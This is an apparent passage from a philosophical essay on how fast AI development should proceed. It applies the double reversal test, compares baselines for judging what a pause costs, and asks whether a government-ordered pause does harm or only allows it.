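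The most important quantity in the small model is how much a year of delay lowers the chance of catastrophe. Nobody has measured it, and since no such catastrophe has ever happened, there is no record of how often one occurs. Bostrom tries rates of safety progress from zero to 99% a year. Gan sets the speed of safety learning so that his model matches a 40% chance of catastrophe under safety regulation, which is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan describes all his numbers as a scenario and says that no evidence guides the values he gives to national survival and control.

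Someone who is very uncertain how fast the risk falls can still have reason to favour delay or speed. Suppose they think a year's delay is equally likely to lower the risk by 0.2 points or by 2 points. The average is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 0.63, so they should favour delay. If their guesses were 0.1 and 0.5, the average would be 0.3, and they should favour speed. Today's pace would be the best choice only if the average were very close to the threshold.

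The plausible ranges for the inputs are so wide that a defender of today's pace could still find values for which that pace comes out best. But if they chose the values to get that result, the calculation would not be an independent reason for keeping the pace. They would need to settle on the inputs first, from evidence about safety research and the losses from delay, and then calculate which pace comes out best.

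## The double reversal test when the pace itself is changing

The pace of AI can change without anyone deciding to change it, for instance because chips run short or researchers find a better method. Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test uses such changes. It applies to someone who thinks raising a quantity and lowering it would both be bad, even if they have already given a reason, such as the disruption of switching.

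### The poisoned water supply

Suppose a chemical has got into the water supply and nobody can remove it. It will cause mild brain damage that makes everyone a little less intelligent. Scientists have just developed a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount. Bostrom and Ord think people should clearly take it, since it would only keep their intelligence at its current level.

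Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear from the water. Because the therapy is permanent, people will recover from the damage and become more intelligent than they were before the disaster. To stay as they are, they would have to poison the water themselves or have brain surgery, which Bostrom and Ord call absurd. But if they let their intelligence rise, they will end up as intelligent as the therapy would have made them without the poison. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case for the therapy even if there had been no poison, unless someone can point to a relevant difference between the two cases.

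"Status quo" has different meanings in the two stages. When the poison arrives, keeping the status quo means acting to hold intelligence at its present level. When the poison disappears, the status quo can also mean what happens if nobody intervenes, which is that intelligence rises. Someone attached to the present level would take the therapy and later reverse it. Bostrom and Ord think that comparing a person's answers at the two stages reveals how much this attachment affects their judgement. They also think the second answer already accounts for transition costs and risk, because anyone worried enough about either would want to stop the rise.

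The double reversal test does not always favour change. If something were about to make everyone shorter, it might be sensible to give people growth hormone to keep them at today's height, since clothes and buildings fit people of that height. If the threat then disappeared, it might be sensible to stop the hormone for the same reason.

### A chip shortage and a discovery

Clarke wrote in 2016 that no philosopher appeared to have applied the double reversal test in a published article or book. There is little sign that this has changed.

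For an AI version of the test, suppose that a chip shortage halves the pace of AI progress. Governments can restore the pace by paying for software that makes every chip do twice as much work and letting all developers use it. A few years later the shortage ends. If developers keep the software, AI will advance twice as fast as it did before the shortage. Should governments withdraw the software?

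In the mirror case, a discovery doubles the pace, and governments can keep it at its original level by limiting developers' computing power. Later, researchers exhaust the discovery's benefits, so AI will advance at half its original pace if the limit stays. Should governments lift the limit?

| Answers | After a chip shortage | After a discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Take the measure, then keep it | A case for doubling today's pace | A case for halving today's pace |
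| Take the measure, then end it | Today's pace is better than half or double | Today's pace is better than half or double |
| Take no measure | Half of today's pace is acceptable | Double today's pace is acceptable |

The last row assumes that the person has no objection to the measure itself, such as its cost to taxpayers.

People who give the answers in the middle row are consistent. Under the simple reversal test, they still have to explain why today's pace is better than a faster or slower one, but the double test gives them no further reason to change their minds.

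The answers in the top row are less reliable than they look. Someone may restore the pace after a shortage because they are attached to its present value, and later keep the software because they are reluctant to act. A person with both biases would therefore seem to make a case for acceleration, even if they had no opinion about the best pace. In the mirror case, the same biases would lead them to impose the limit and then leave it in place, which would seem to make a case for a slowdown. Together, their answers would imply that doubling and halving the pace are both improvements. That could be true, but bias is a more likely explanation.

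Both cases are worth using, because with the shortage alone, "take the measure, then keep it" can only support acceleration. Hofmann (2020), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, argues that the forces behind unwarranted optimism about technology may be as strong as status quo bias, and proposes a separate test for them.

The second question is also easier to answer in the water example than in the AI cases. Hardly anyone would poison a water supply to keep people's intelligence down, perhaps partly because poisoning people is wrong whatever the results. Bostrom and Ord accept that the two stages may differ in this way. Withdrawing software or lifting a limit is much less shocking. Governments often end emergency measures when the emergency is over, and it isn't absurd to expect them to do so here.

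Bostrom and Ord also imagine a series of poisonings, each followed by the therapy and a recovery, so that people become much more intelligent in stages. They challenge the reader to find a stage at which people should refuse the therapy or preserve the damage. If a series of chip shortages were each offset by software and followed by a recovery, the pace would double each time, and after ten shortages AI would advance 1,024 times as fast as today. Most people would want governments to withdraw the software well before then.

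### Whether both routes have the same consequences

Bostrom and Ord's conclusion depends on the two routes having equivalent consequences. In their example, people end up equally intelligent whether or not there was ever any poison. But AI capabilities accumulate, so two routes that end at the same pace of progress can leave AI at different levels of capability.

Suppose AI advances by one unit a year, a shortage lasts three years, and governments use software to restore the pace at once. When the shortage ends and the pace doubles, AI has advanced by three units. If governments had doubled the pace at the start, without a shortage, it would have advanced by six. AI ends up advancing by two units a year either way, but someone who keeps the software after the shortage accepts a doubling that starts three years later. They might reject the same doubling today because safety researchers need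 those three years. Someone else might accept it today but not in three years, when AI could be close to a dangerous level.

If the shortage lasted only a month, most of this difference would disappear, and anyone who would allow the doubling afterwards would need a very good reason to reject it today.

Delays in responding matter too. If governments take a year to restore the pace after a shortage, AI falls six months behind its old schedule and stays behind unless they then push it faster than the old pace. If they take a year to respond to a discovery, AI is a year ahead of its old schedule. A one-year pause would put it back on schedule, but it would not remove the new capabilities, especially if developers had published the models. In this respect a slow year is easier to reverse than a fast one, although nobody can bring back the people who died waiting for a medicine.

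*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives another reason why the order of events matters. It distinguishes the danger of each month spent with a model of a given capability from the danger of each advance to a stronger model. Safety research reduces both dangers, and its results continue to protect people from later models.

Suppose AI advances by three units in two years. It could advance by one unit in the first year and two in the second, or by two and then one, reaching the same level on the same date either way. If the fast year comes first, people live with more capable models for longer, and most of the advance happens before researchers have learned much about safety. So the slow year should come first, unless researchers learn much faster from stronger models, a possibility that Gan also considers.

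In Gan's main example, a laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research for a time and then follows its original development path. Computing power quadruples every year, so a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power, rather than half, to keep to that path. If it puts everything it can spare into safety, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% if it develops AI at full speed from the start. These figures rest on forecasters' judgements, but they show how the same speeds can be much safer later. So someone who would accept a fast pace after a shortage need not accept it now.

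Ending a restraint may not restore the earlier situation either. In Gan's model of a pause agreed between two rivals, the longer the pause has lasted, the less time a cheating follower needs to catch up. Over two years, that catch-up time falls by about the same amount whether full-speed development would have taken 18 months or 36. But a leader pausing alone would do best to pause immediately in the faster case and almost 15 months after the start in the slower one.

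### Costs that someone has already paid

In 2009 the philosopher Christian Weidemann accepted that the double reversal test is sometimes useful, but objected that it can obscure the practical question, which for many enhancements may be whether the benefits outweigh the transition costs.

Suppose a disease lowers life expectancy and a government builds hospitals in response. If doctors then find a cure, hardly anyone would want to demolish the hospitals. But this does not show that the government should have built them if the disease had never appeared, because keeping a hospital costs much less than building and running a new one.

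The same can happen with AI. Suppose the software for the chip shortage costs 3 units to develop and almost nothing to keep. Restoring the pace during the shortage brings 4 units of benefit, and letting it double afterwards brings another 2. Governments should pay for the software and keep it after the shortage ends. Without a shortage, however, they would be paying 3 units for a benefit of 2. Doubling the pace today would therefore be a mistake, even though both answers in the double reversal test are right.

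Bostrom and Ord are right that the second answer covers some transition costs. Schools would have to adapt to more intelligent children whether or not there had been any poison. But the answer leaves out the cost of the measure itself, because by then people have already paid it. This hardly matters in the water example, since the therapy is affordable. A programme large enough to double the pace of AI could be extremely expensive.

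One could change the example so that the software stops working when the shortage ends and governments have to pay full price to replace it. But deciding whether to replace it would then be almost the same as deciding whether to speed AI up today, so the shortage would add very little to the example.

### Calling the pace right before and after it changed

Something like the mirror case may already have happened. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many AI tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score from December 2021 to December 2025 and reports a 90% acceleration in April 2024. In the underlying calculation, the best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that month and 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast. The estimate rests on only 17 record scores, and its 90% interval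 runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times as fast.

Someone might have said in early 2024 that AI should go neither 10% slower nor 10% faster, and said the same at the end of 2025. We again assume that going too fast is as bad as going too slowly. They were right the first time only if the best pace was between 7.9 and 8.8 points a year, and right the second time only if it was between 14.7 and 16.2. Both answers can be right only if the best pace nearly doubled too, so to defend both they must name something besides the actual pace that changed.

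Someone who rejected only halving and doubling has an easier position to defend. If the best pace was 12 points a year throughout, either halving or doubling the pace would have made things worse on both occasions.

The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and on those three, separate trends for reasoning models and other models fitted the data best. Reasoning models may explain why the pace rose, but they don't explain why a faster pace would now be best. The best pace would have risen only if something had made speed safer or delay more harmful. For example, safety research might have become more productive, or regulators might have learned to act sooner. The improvement would also have to be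 large, since a small one would justify only a slightly faster pace.

The website Globaia reports that Anthropic planned a check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, but dropped the check before METR reached conclusions on it. Without figures on that split, outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic's safety work has kept up with the faster pace.

People may also have changed their minds. Someone who expected faster AI progress to cause disasters, and saw none, could reasonably come to accept the faster pace. But they should then say they were wrong in early 2024 to reject a slightly faster pace.

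Another possible reply is that the pace did not really change. *General capability*, a forum post, compares the Epoch index to IQ, where an equal rise in score need not mean an equal rise in ability. On this view, 15 points in 2025 might be no more progress than 8 points in 2023. Other measures make this reply less convincing. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that the length of the tasks AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, so doublings came roughly twice as often. It predicts slower growth again in 2026 or 2027. If growth does slow, people who still call the pace right will have to explain why the best pace has fallen.

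In the surveys of AI researchers, the share who wanted slower progress stayed at about a third between autumn 2023 and December 2024. If researchers had a fixed pace in mind, more of them should have wanted a slowdown after AI sped up. But the totals do not show whether individuals changed their answers, and many respondents may not have noticed the acceleration by December 2024; Epoch AI used another year of data to date it.

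## Three baselines for saying what a pause costs

Epoch AI estimates that the best AI systems have been improving nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as they were before. If that is right, people could describe a law that restored the earlier pace as a loss or as a return to normal, depending on their baseline. The common claim that a pause would lead to deaths also depends on a baseline.

### What each baseline makes of a pause

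Each of the three baselines is a course that AI capabilities could take from the day a pause begins:

- On the current-pace baseline, capabilities keep rising at the rate of a chosen date, such as the day the pause begins.
- On the no-development baseline, capabilities stay at their present level, though people can go on using the systems that already exist.
- On the counterfactual trajectory, capabilities rise as they would have without the pause, however fast or slow that would have been.

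Suppose AI advanced by one unit this past year. Without a pause, it would advance by two units next year and three the year after. If governments stop all progress for a year, developers then resume where they left off and advance by two units in the second year.

After the two years, AI has advanced by two units. It would have advanced by five on the counterfactual trajectory, so the pause has left it three units behind that baseline. At today's pace it would have advanced by two, so it is level with that baseline, though it was one unit behind after the first year. On the no-development baseline, AI is two units ahead. A pause can never put AI behind this baseline, because even a complete and permanent halt would match it.

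Each of the three baselines can be described as the status quo. Nebel points out that different outcomes may count as the status quo by different criteria. For a Coca-Cola drinker, it might be the familiar brand or the familiar taste. With AI, the current-pace baseline preserves today's speed, the no-development baseline preserves today's systems, and the counterfactual trajectory preserves today's policy of not pausing. Anyone who compares a pause with the status quo therefore has to specify which baseline they mean.

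### One example from three baselines

Suppose governments can let AI continue on its trajectory, hold it to today's pace, or halt it. Continuing would save 1,000 patients and cause 500 expected accident deaths. "Expected" means an average over the possible outcomes, so this could be a 5% chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people. Holding today's pace would save 500 patients and cause 250 expected deaths. Halting would save no patients and cause no accident deaths.

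The last three columns of the table compare the net number of lives saved with each baseline.

| Option | Patients saved | Accident deaths | Net lives saved | Against the trajectory | Against today's pace | Against no development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 0 | +250 | +500 |
| Hold today's pace | 500 | 250 | 250 | −250 | 0 | +250 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | −500 | −250 | 0 |

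Holding today's pace counts as a loss of 250 lives, no change, or a gain of 250, depending on the baseline. But in every column, continuing is 250 lives better than holding, and holding is 250 better than halting. If V(x) is the net number of lives saved by option x, and b is the baseline, the score of x is V(x) − V(b). When we subtract one option's score from another's, V(b) cancels out, so people who only compare totals will reach the same decision from any baseline.

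The baseline matters once someone gives losses more weight than gains. Suppose a person counts every loss three times as heavily as a gain of the same size, and scores patients and accident victims separately because they are different people. Compared with the trajectory, holding today's pace loses 500 patients (−1,500) and prevents 250 accident deaths (+250), for a total of −1,250. The same calculation gives the other scores.

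| Option | Against the trajectory | Against today's pace | Against no development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | −250 | −500 |
| Hold today's pace | −1,250 | 0 | −250 |
| Halt | −2,500 | −1,250 | 0 |

Now the option that matches the baseline ranks first in each case. Three people can agree on every fact and use the same weights, yet the one who starts from the trajectory should continue it, the one who starts from today's pace should hold it, and the one who starts from no development should halt.

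The choice of baseline changes the decision only at some weights. In the example, faster development saves two patients for each accident death it causes, so going faster than the baseline looks bad only if losses count more than twice as heavily as gains. If losses count the same as gains, or one and a half times as heavily, continuing comes first from all three baselines. If AI saved ten patients for each accident death, the weight would have to be above ten for the choice of baseline to change the decision.

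The baselines disagree in the second table because losses count triple and because each group is scored separately, so one group's gain doesn't fully cancel another group's equal loss. Suppose a person instead added up the lives first and tripled the total only if it was negative. Holding today's pace would then score −750 against the trajectory, and continuing would score +250 against today's pace. Continuing would come first from every baseline, as it does when losses have no extra weight.

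Experiments suggest that people often treat losses and gains differently. Bostrom and Ord describe one in which a disease was expected to kill 600 people. Some participants chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% preferred the certain result. Others chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die, and only 22% preferred the certain result. The two pairs of options were identical, but the baseline in the first wording is that everyone dies, and in the second it is that nobody does. People may likewise react differently when told that AI would save 1,000 patients than when told that 1,000 patients would die because of a pause.

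Loss-weighting also gives a defender of today's pace an easy answer to the reversal test, which is that both a slower and a faster pace would be worse because the losses would count for more than the gains. The value of a pace was a smooth curve in the argument that local optima are rare, but heavy loss-weighting puts a sharp peak in that curve at the baseline, wherever the baseline is. If AI were moving at half its present speed, the same person could defend that speed in the same way. Their preference follows the status quo, which Nebel treats as the sign of status quo bias. To show that it is more than a bias, they need a reason to think that people have a special claim to what today's pace would bring them.

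### Three accounts of harm

One such reason is that harming people is worse than failing to help them, so a loss could deserve extra weight when it is a harm rather than a missed benefit. To use this reason, we need an account of harm, and the main accounts favour different baselines.

The counterfactual account of harm compares how people fare with how they would otherwise have fared, so it matches the counterfactual trajectory baseline. On this account, the halt harms the 1,000 patients because they would have lived without it.

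The main difficulty is that the account seems to count every missed benefit as a harm. In an example that *Harm* takes from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, yet it seems wrong to say that Batman harmed him. A company that decides not to develop a medicine may be like Batman, but a government that forbids the company to develop it is more like the Joker, since it stops someone else from providing the benefit.

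Klocksiem (2022), in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account*, defends the account by separating whether a harm exists from who is responsible for it. One could then hold that untreated patients suffer a harm without holding that the company harmed them. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg raise three sets of problems for this defence in *Doing Harm*, so it is not a settled basis for giving the patients' losses extra weight.

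The counterfactual account can also miss harms. In a story Immerman discusses, the basketball coach Bobby Knight chokes a philosopher in a fit of anger, but would have dismembered him if he had not learned some self-control. The philosopher is better off than he would otherwise have been, so on this account the choking does not harm him. An AI company could excuse a dangerous product in the same way if it had been about to release a worse one. Immerman concludes that a baseline should replace the act with something neutral, not with whatever the agent would have done instead.

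*The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* lists overdetermination, where each of several causes would have been enough to produce the result, as another problem. Suppose two companies release similar systems, and either system alone would have caused the same fatal accident. The victims would still have died if only one company had held back, so on the counterfactual account neither release harms them.

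The temporal account, the closest match for the current-pace baseline, compares people after an act with how they were before it. Its main problem is that it can attribute changes to the act that had other causes, such as the worsening disease of Immerman's patient. Immerman concludes that a good baseline must hold such outside causes constant. The patients in the AI example are also ill for reasons unrelated to a pause, so comparing their health before and after it would not show how the pause affected them.

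Temporary benefits cause a further problem. Unruh, whose hybrid account includes the temporal one, discusses a pill that raises Cesar's well-being from zero to ten for a while and then leaves it at one. Cesar ends up better off than if he had never taken the pill, but on the hybrid account he is harmed when the effect wears off, because his well-being falls from ten to one. Critics find this implausible. Similarly, if AI progress sped up for a year and then settled slightly above its old pace, the slowdown would count as a loss when measured from the fast year.

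The critics also object that death doesn't count as a harm under the hybrid account, which is a problem here because every harm in the example is a death. A dead person arguably has no well-being, so there may be nothing to compare with their earlier level. Unruh answers both objections in *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*, but anyone who uses "worse off than before" to assess a pause would first have to accept an answer of this kind.

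A third approach compares people's situation with what they are entitled to. In *Severe Poverty as a Violation of Negative Duties*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge argues that citizens of rich countries harm the world's poor insofar as the poor are worse off than anyone would be under a justly designed global order. His baseline is therefore a just order, rather than the past or what would otherwise have happened.

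This approach favours none of the three AI baselines until somebody says what people are entitled to. A halt harms patients if they are entitled to the treatments that AI would bring, and continuing development harms the victims of AI accidents if people are entitled to live free of that risk. Pogge accepts that standards of social justice are partly controversial, and there is even less agreement about what people are owed from a technology that does not exist yet.

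If both entitlements are real, the baseline is a world in which AI saves all 1,000 patients and kills nobody. Continuing falls short of it by 500 lives, holding today's pace by 750 (500 patients and 250 accident victims), and halting by 1,000. A person who counts losses three times as heavily as gains and scores the two groups separately should still continue, because all these shortfalls are losses and tripling them does not change their order.

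Immerman raises another difficulty for accounts of this kind. He considers one that measures harm by comparing an act with what would have happened if the agent had met all their obligations but done no more. If a parent has to injure an attacking dog with a rock to protect a small child, the parent is obliged to throw the rock, so on this account the rock does not harm the dog, which is clearly false. Similarly, if governments were obliged to halt AI, then on this account the halt could not harm the patients who die as a result, but even someone who supports a halt should be able to admit that it harms them.

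Immerman's own proposal is to compare an act with doing nothing to the people it affects. This gives different baselines for different agents. A company that does nothing builds no AI, whereas a government that does nothing leaves the companies alone, so AI development continues on its current path. Neither baseline is automatically the right one for judging the policy as a whole.

Risberg and Johansson (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that the proposal fails when an agent does several things at once, as governments usually do. Suppose a government halts new AI development and also pays hospitals to make better use of existing systems, and the payments help each patient exactly as much as the halt sets them back. The patients are no worse off than if the government had done nothing. On a literal reading of the proposal, the halt therefore does not harm them, although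 they would have been better off with the payments alone.

### Sunstein on treating the status quo as neutral

American lawyers have had a similar argument about baselines. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours, and over the next three decades it also struck down minimum-wage laws and other protections for workers. In "Lochner's Legacy" (1987), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein blamed these decisions on the Court's choice of baseline. According to "Lochner's Legacy's Legacy" (Bernstein, 2003), Sunstein thought the judges had treated the market under the common law, the body of rules made by earlier courts, as part of nature. They judged new laws as departures from this supposedly natural state, although the law had created it too.

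In *The Partial Constitution*, Sunstein (1993) makes the same complaint about the constitutional law of his time. He thinks it treats existing arrangements as neutral and just, and any departure from them as partisan. In his view, a government needs a reason to leave things as they are, just as it needs one to change them.

The pace of AI also depends partly on law. Copyright affects which data companies can use, liability rules settle who pays for accidents, and export controls limit who can buy advanced chips. A government that declines to pause AI still enforces these rules, so by Sunstein's reasoning it cannot defend the resulting pace merely by saying that it has not interfered. This standard is stricter than the reversal test, because Sunstein would ask for reasons from any government that leaves the pace alone, even one that takes no view on whether another pace would be better. Supporters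 of a halt would need reasons too, since a world without new AI is not a neutral baseline either.

Bernstein disputes Sunstein's history. He denies that the judges thought the common law was part of nature, that they were trying to protect the existing distribution of wealth, and that the Court later changed course because it had stopped treating government inaction as the baseline. In *Reply*, Sunstein (2003) says that his article was not a work of legal history, but he still sees a close connection between the Court's narrow view of what governments may regulate and its use of common law baselines. The argument about AI does not depend on which of them is right about the judges.

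Bennett raises a more serious objection for AI in *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, a review of Sunstein's book. Bennett complains that Sunstein never makes clear what counts as a good enough reason and often relies on the status quo himself. For example, Sunstein supports extensive regulation of broadcasters but only mild regulation of newspapers, which is how American law already treated them.

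Sunstein also defends existing property rights because they protect people's expectations and let them plan. Bennett asks how governments should weigh this. Considering each regulation separately could let many small ones together destroy the security that property is meant to provide, but considering them all together reopens the whole system with every new proposal. AI rules raise the same problem. A reporting duty, a limit on chips and a six-month pause might each upset few plans, but together they might make a company's investment worthless.

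### Whether any of the baselines is principled

The counterfactual trajectory is the most defensible baseline for deciding whether to pause, because governments need to know what difference the pause would make. But nobody can observe that trajectory once a pause has begun. Suppose officials think that without a pause, AI is equally likely to save 1,000 patients or, if progress stalls, only 200. They should then expect a halt to mean 600 fewer patients saved, and later evidence may never show which estimate was right.

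The trajectory also depends on what others would have done. If companies would have stopped for a year anyway after a serious accident, a law that made them stop for that year would not delay progress. It also depends on what the government would otherwise have done. Suppose a parliament votes to hold AI to today's pace as a compromise. If it would otherwise have done nothing, 500 more patients die because of the law and 250 fewer people die in accidents. If it would otherwise have voted for a halt, the same law saves 500 patients and causes 250 accident deaths. People who use this baseline should say which alternative they have in mind.

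The current-pace baseline avoids these guesses about what would have happened, but it depends on the date. A limit set halfway between the pace before April 2024 and the faster pace since then would be a gain measured from the earlier pace and a loss measured from the later one. A date could matter if people made important plans then because of a promise or a law. Without something like that, there is no reason to treat the pace on the day a debate begins as special.

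The no-development baseline needs neither a forecast nor a date at which to measure the pace of development, but it can leave out people's reasonable expectations. A patient may have put off a risky operation because doctors expected a better treatment within a few years. Companies may have built laboratories under laws that allowed their research. A halt would leave the patient and the companies worse off for having relied on continued progress, and comparing the halt with no development doesn't count that loss.

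Expectations do not identify one correct baseline either. Few people plan around an exact pace of AI progress, and most also expect not to die in an accident caused by somebody else's AI system. An investor who bet on rapid progress after governments had announced a pause would have a weak complaint. Reasonable expectations support counting particular losses, such as the patient's, more than they support treating every shortfall from a forecast as a loss.

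The philosopher Alastair Norcross would give up the search for a single baseline. As Eggleston describes his view in *Some Acts Really Harm*, we can say that an act leaves someone worse off than one alternative and better off than another, but not that it simply harms them. Holding today's pace would save 500 fewer patients than continuing and 500 more than halting. On this view, there would be no further fact about whether it harmed patients. Eggleston defends the ordinary view that some acts really harm people. Someone who only adds up lives can decide using Norcross's comparisons alone.

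Someone can also give certain deaths more weight without using a baseline, for example by counting each accident death three times as heavily as the death of an untreated patient, whatever the current pace is. Continuing would then score 1,000 − 1,500, or −500, holding today's pace would score −250, and halting would score zero. Halting would be best whichever baseline the scores were measured from. This person would have to explain why a death that AI causes is worse than one it could have prevented.

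## Whether the baseline decides if a pause does harm or allows it

Suppose a government orders developers to stop all large training runs for a year. As a result, 1,000 patients die whom new AI systems would have saved, but the order also prevents 500 expected deaths from accidents. An opponent might say the government killed the patients. A supporter might answer that disease killed them and the government only failed to help. The difference matters to anyone who thinks doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

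One argument is that whether a government that pauses AI does harm or allows it depends on an arbitrary choice of baseline. If the baseline is the expected course of AI, on which the patients live, the government takes something away from them, so it seems to do harm. If the baseline is no AI development, the patients would have died anyway, so the government only withholds a benefit. If nothing makes either baseline the correct one, there is no fact about whether the government does harm or allows it.

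The argument assumes that taking something away counts as doing harm, while withholding it only counts as allowing harm. But whether patients suffer a loss or miss a gain depends on how they fare, not on how the government is involved, so it is possible to allow a loss or actively prevent a gain. The neighbour who doesn't water the houseplants only allows them to die, though a healthy plant that dies has clearly lost something. The Joker actively prevents a gain when he talks Batman out of giving Robin the golf clubs.

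So three claims need separate arguments:

- The baseline decides whether the patients suffer a loss or miss a gain.
- The baseline decides whether the government does harm or allows it.
- The baseline decides whether the order is wrong.

Almost by definition, the baseline determines whether an outcome counts as a loss or a gain, since a loss is a fall below some baseline. Whether it also determines if a pause does harm or allows it depends on which theory of the distinction between doing and allowing is correct.

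### Foot's harmful sequences

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, distinguishes two kinds of allowing. One, which she calls enabling, is removing an obstacle, such as pulling out a plug. The other is failing to step in when there is "a sequence thought of as somehow already in train". On her account, people do harm only if they start a harmful sequence or keep one going.

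The harmful sequence that kills the patients is their disease, which the government didn't start. The government's order stops other people from building an obstacle to the disease. This differs slightly from removing an obstacle that already exists, but it is much more like enabling than like infecting somebody, so on Foot's account the government probably allows the deaths. This holds whether we compare the order with the expected course of AI or with no development, because the disease is under way in either case. We need a baseline only to say that the order leaves the patients worse off.

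The research could also be seen as a sequence under way, which the government interrupts, since the words "thought of as" suggest that what counts as already in train depends partly on how people see the situation. But interrupting the research interferes with the researchers. To do harm to the patients in Foot's sense, the government would have to start a new sequence that reaches them, and what reaches them is still the existing disease.

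### Quinn on action and Bennett on alternatives

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) argues that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his account, an agent does harm, or exercises harmful positive agency, when their most direct contribution to the harm is an action, and allows harm when that contribution is a failure to prevent it.

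Issuing and enforcing an order is an action. Quinn also treats removing a barrier as doing harm, so it would not help the government to point out that the disease caused the deaths. His account therefore suggests that the government does harm rather than allows it, again under either baseline.

The existing law might make a difference. Suppose large training runs are already illegal without a licence, every licence expires on 31 December, and the government lets them expire. The patients fare as they would under the order, but the government's latest contribution is an omission. A critic can reply that the government still acts when it enforces the licensing law. This reply is strong if officials have to shut down a data centre, and weaker if every developer obeys. Anyone who says that the government only allows the deaths here is taking the licensing law for granted, as Sunstein complained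 that American judges took the common law for granted.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (not the Bennett who reviewed Sunstein's book) holds, roughly, that people are positively relevant to an outcome if most of the ways they could have behaved would not have led to it. Someone who kills a slug by pouring salt on it is positively relevant to its death, because almost anything else they might have done would have spared it. Someone who lets a slug die by not moving it out of the path of a car is not, because almost anything else they might have done would also have left it there.

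On Bennett's account, an order to stop training runs counts as positive because most of what a government could do in a given week would not stop them. Applying the account requires no view about the normal course of events or what the patients are owed, but it does require facts about what would follow from each alternative and a way of counting the alternatives. Counting is already hard for the movements of a human body, and nobody has a natural way of counting the laws a parliament might pass.

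The method also misclassifies some cases. Frances Howard-Snyder describes an assassin called Sassan, who shoots his victim while a second assassin waits across the street, ready to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Most of what Sassan could have done would have ended in the victim's death, so on Bennett's account he is only negatively relevant to it, even though he pulled the trigger. Similarly, suppose a court was ready to stop the training runs if the government did not. The government's order would then count as allowing harm only because of what the court would have done.

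Bennett thinks that his distinction has no moral importance in itself. He suggests that killing seems worse than letting die because killing is usually easier to avoid. A government can easily avoid ordering a pause. On his view that ease is what matters, and it makes no further moral difference whether the pause counts as doing harm or allowing it.

### Who owns or supplies the protection

Fiona Woollard develops Foot's account by asking when a fact is part of a harmful sequence rather than just a background condition. The absence of a barrier is normally a background condition, but it can be part of the sequence if the barrier belongs to the victim. An agent merely allows harm if their only connection with it is the absence of a barrier, where that absence is a background condition and concerns the agent's own body or belongings.

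A treatment that nobody has developed is not a barrier that the patients own. If the government switched off a monitoring system that the patients had bought and that was keeping them alive, it would do them harm. A company that stops its own training runs allows harm, because it only declines to use its own resources for the patients. A government order to stop training is a harder case, because the computers belong to neither the government nor the patients. Woollard also recognises that someone can do harm by affecting what belongs to a third party, so the order might count as doing harm.

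On this account, the distinction between doing and allowing harm relies on a baseline of entitlements, and it may also rely on a baseline of what is normal. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of Woollard's book, argues that her use of "normal presuppositions" is one reason she seems unable to account for some clear cases of doing harm. If what people normally presuppose about AI affects the distinction, those who take continued progress for granted could classify an order to pause differently from those who take only today's systems for granted.

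Jeff McMahan holds that people who withdraw protection merely allow harm if they supplied it themselves and it either requires more from them or is not yet working. Otherwise they do harm. In one of his cases, a firefighter places a net below a man who has jumped from a burning building, and the man's enemy kills him by taking it away. In another, a client learns that his accountant is about to give a tenth of the client's income to save people in a poor village, and calls to stop him. McMahanthinks the client only lets the villagers die.

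The treatments in the example are not yet working, and the companies would supply them. A company that stops its own runs is therefore like the man who telephones his accountant, and a government that stops the company is more like the enemy with the net. Samuel Rickless thinks the enemy's malice distorts our reaction, and that a passer-by who moved the net to catch five other people would only allow the first man to die. A government that stops AI to prevent accidents resembles the passer-by more than the enemy.

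Matthew Hanser uses a separate category for preventing people from being saved, and it fits the order almost exactly. He considers such prevention morally equivalent to allowing harm, other things being equal, but worse if the resources the victims need do not belong to the agent.

The table compares the order with a company's own decision to start no new runs.

| Account | Government orders the stop | Company starts no new runs | Where a baseline enters |
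|---|---|---|---|
| Foot | Probably allows harm | Allows harm | In calling the deaths a harm |
| Quinn | Does harm | Allows harm | In calling the deaths a harm |
| Bennett | Does harm, unless most alternatives also lead to a stop | Allows harm | In calling the deaths a harm |
| Woollard | Unclear | Allows harm | In what belongs to whom, and perhaps in what is normal |
| McMahan | Does harm | Allows harm | In who supplies the protection |
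| Hanser | Prevents people from being saved | Probably allows harm | In who owns the resources, which affects only how serious it is |

On most of these accounts, whether a pause does harm or allows it depends on who stops the training runs. Woollard's is the only account on which the answer might change if the baseline were no AI development instead of the expected course of AI.

### Kagan's problem with defaults

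Baselines matter much more in theories that define doing harm by what would have happened without the agent. According to the simplest of these, people do harm if the harm would not have happened had they never existed. If the government had never existed, there might be no courts, no electricity grid and no AI industry, and the patients would have died of their disease, so the government only allows their deaths. If we imagine instead that the government exists but everyone in it is on holiday, the companies train their models and the patients live, so the government does harm. Here the choice of baseline decides whether the government does harm or allows it, as the argument about arbitrariness claims.

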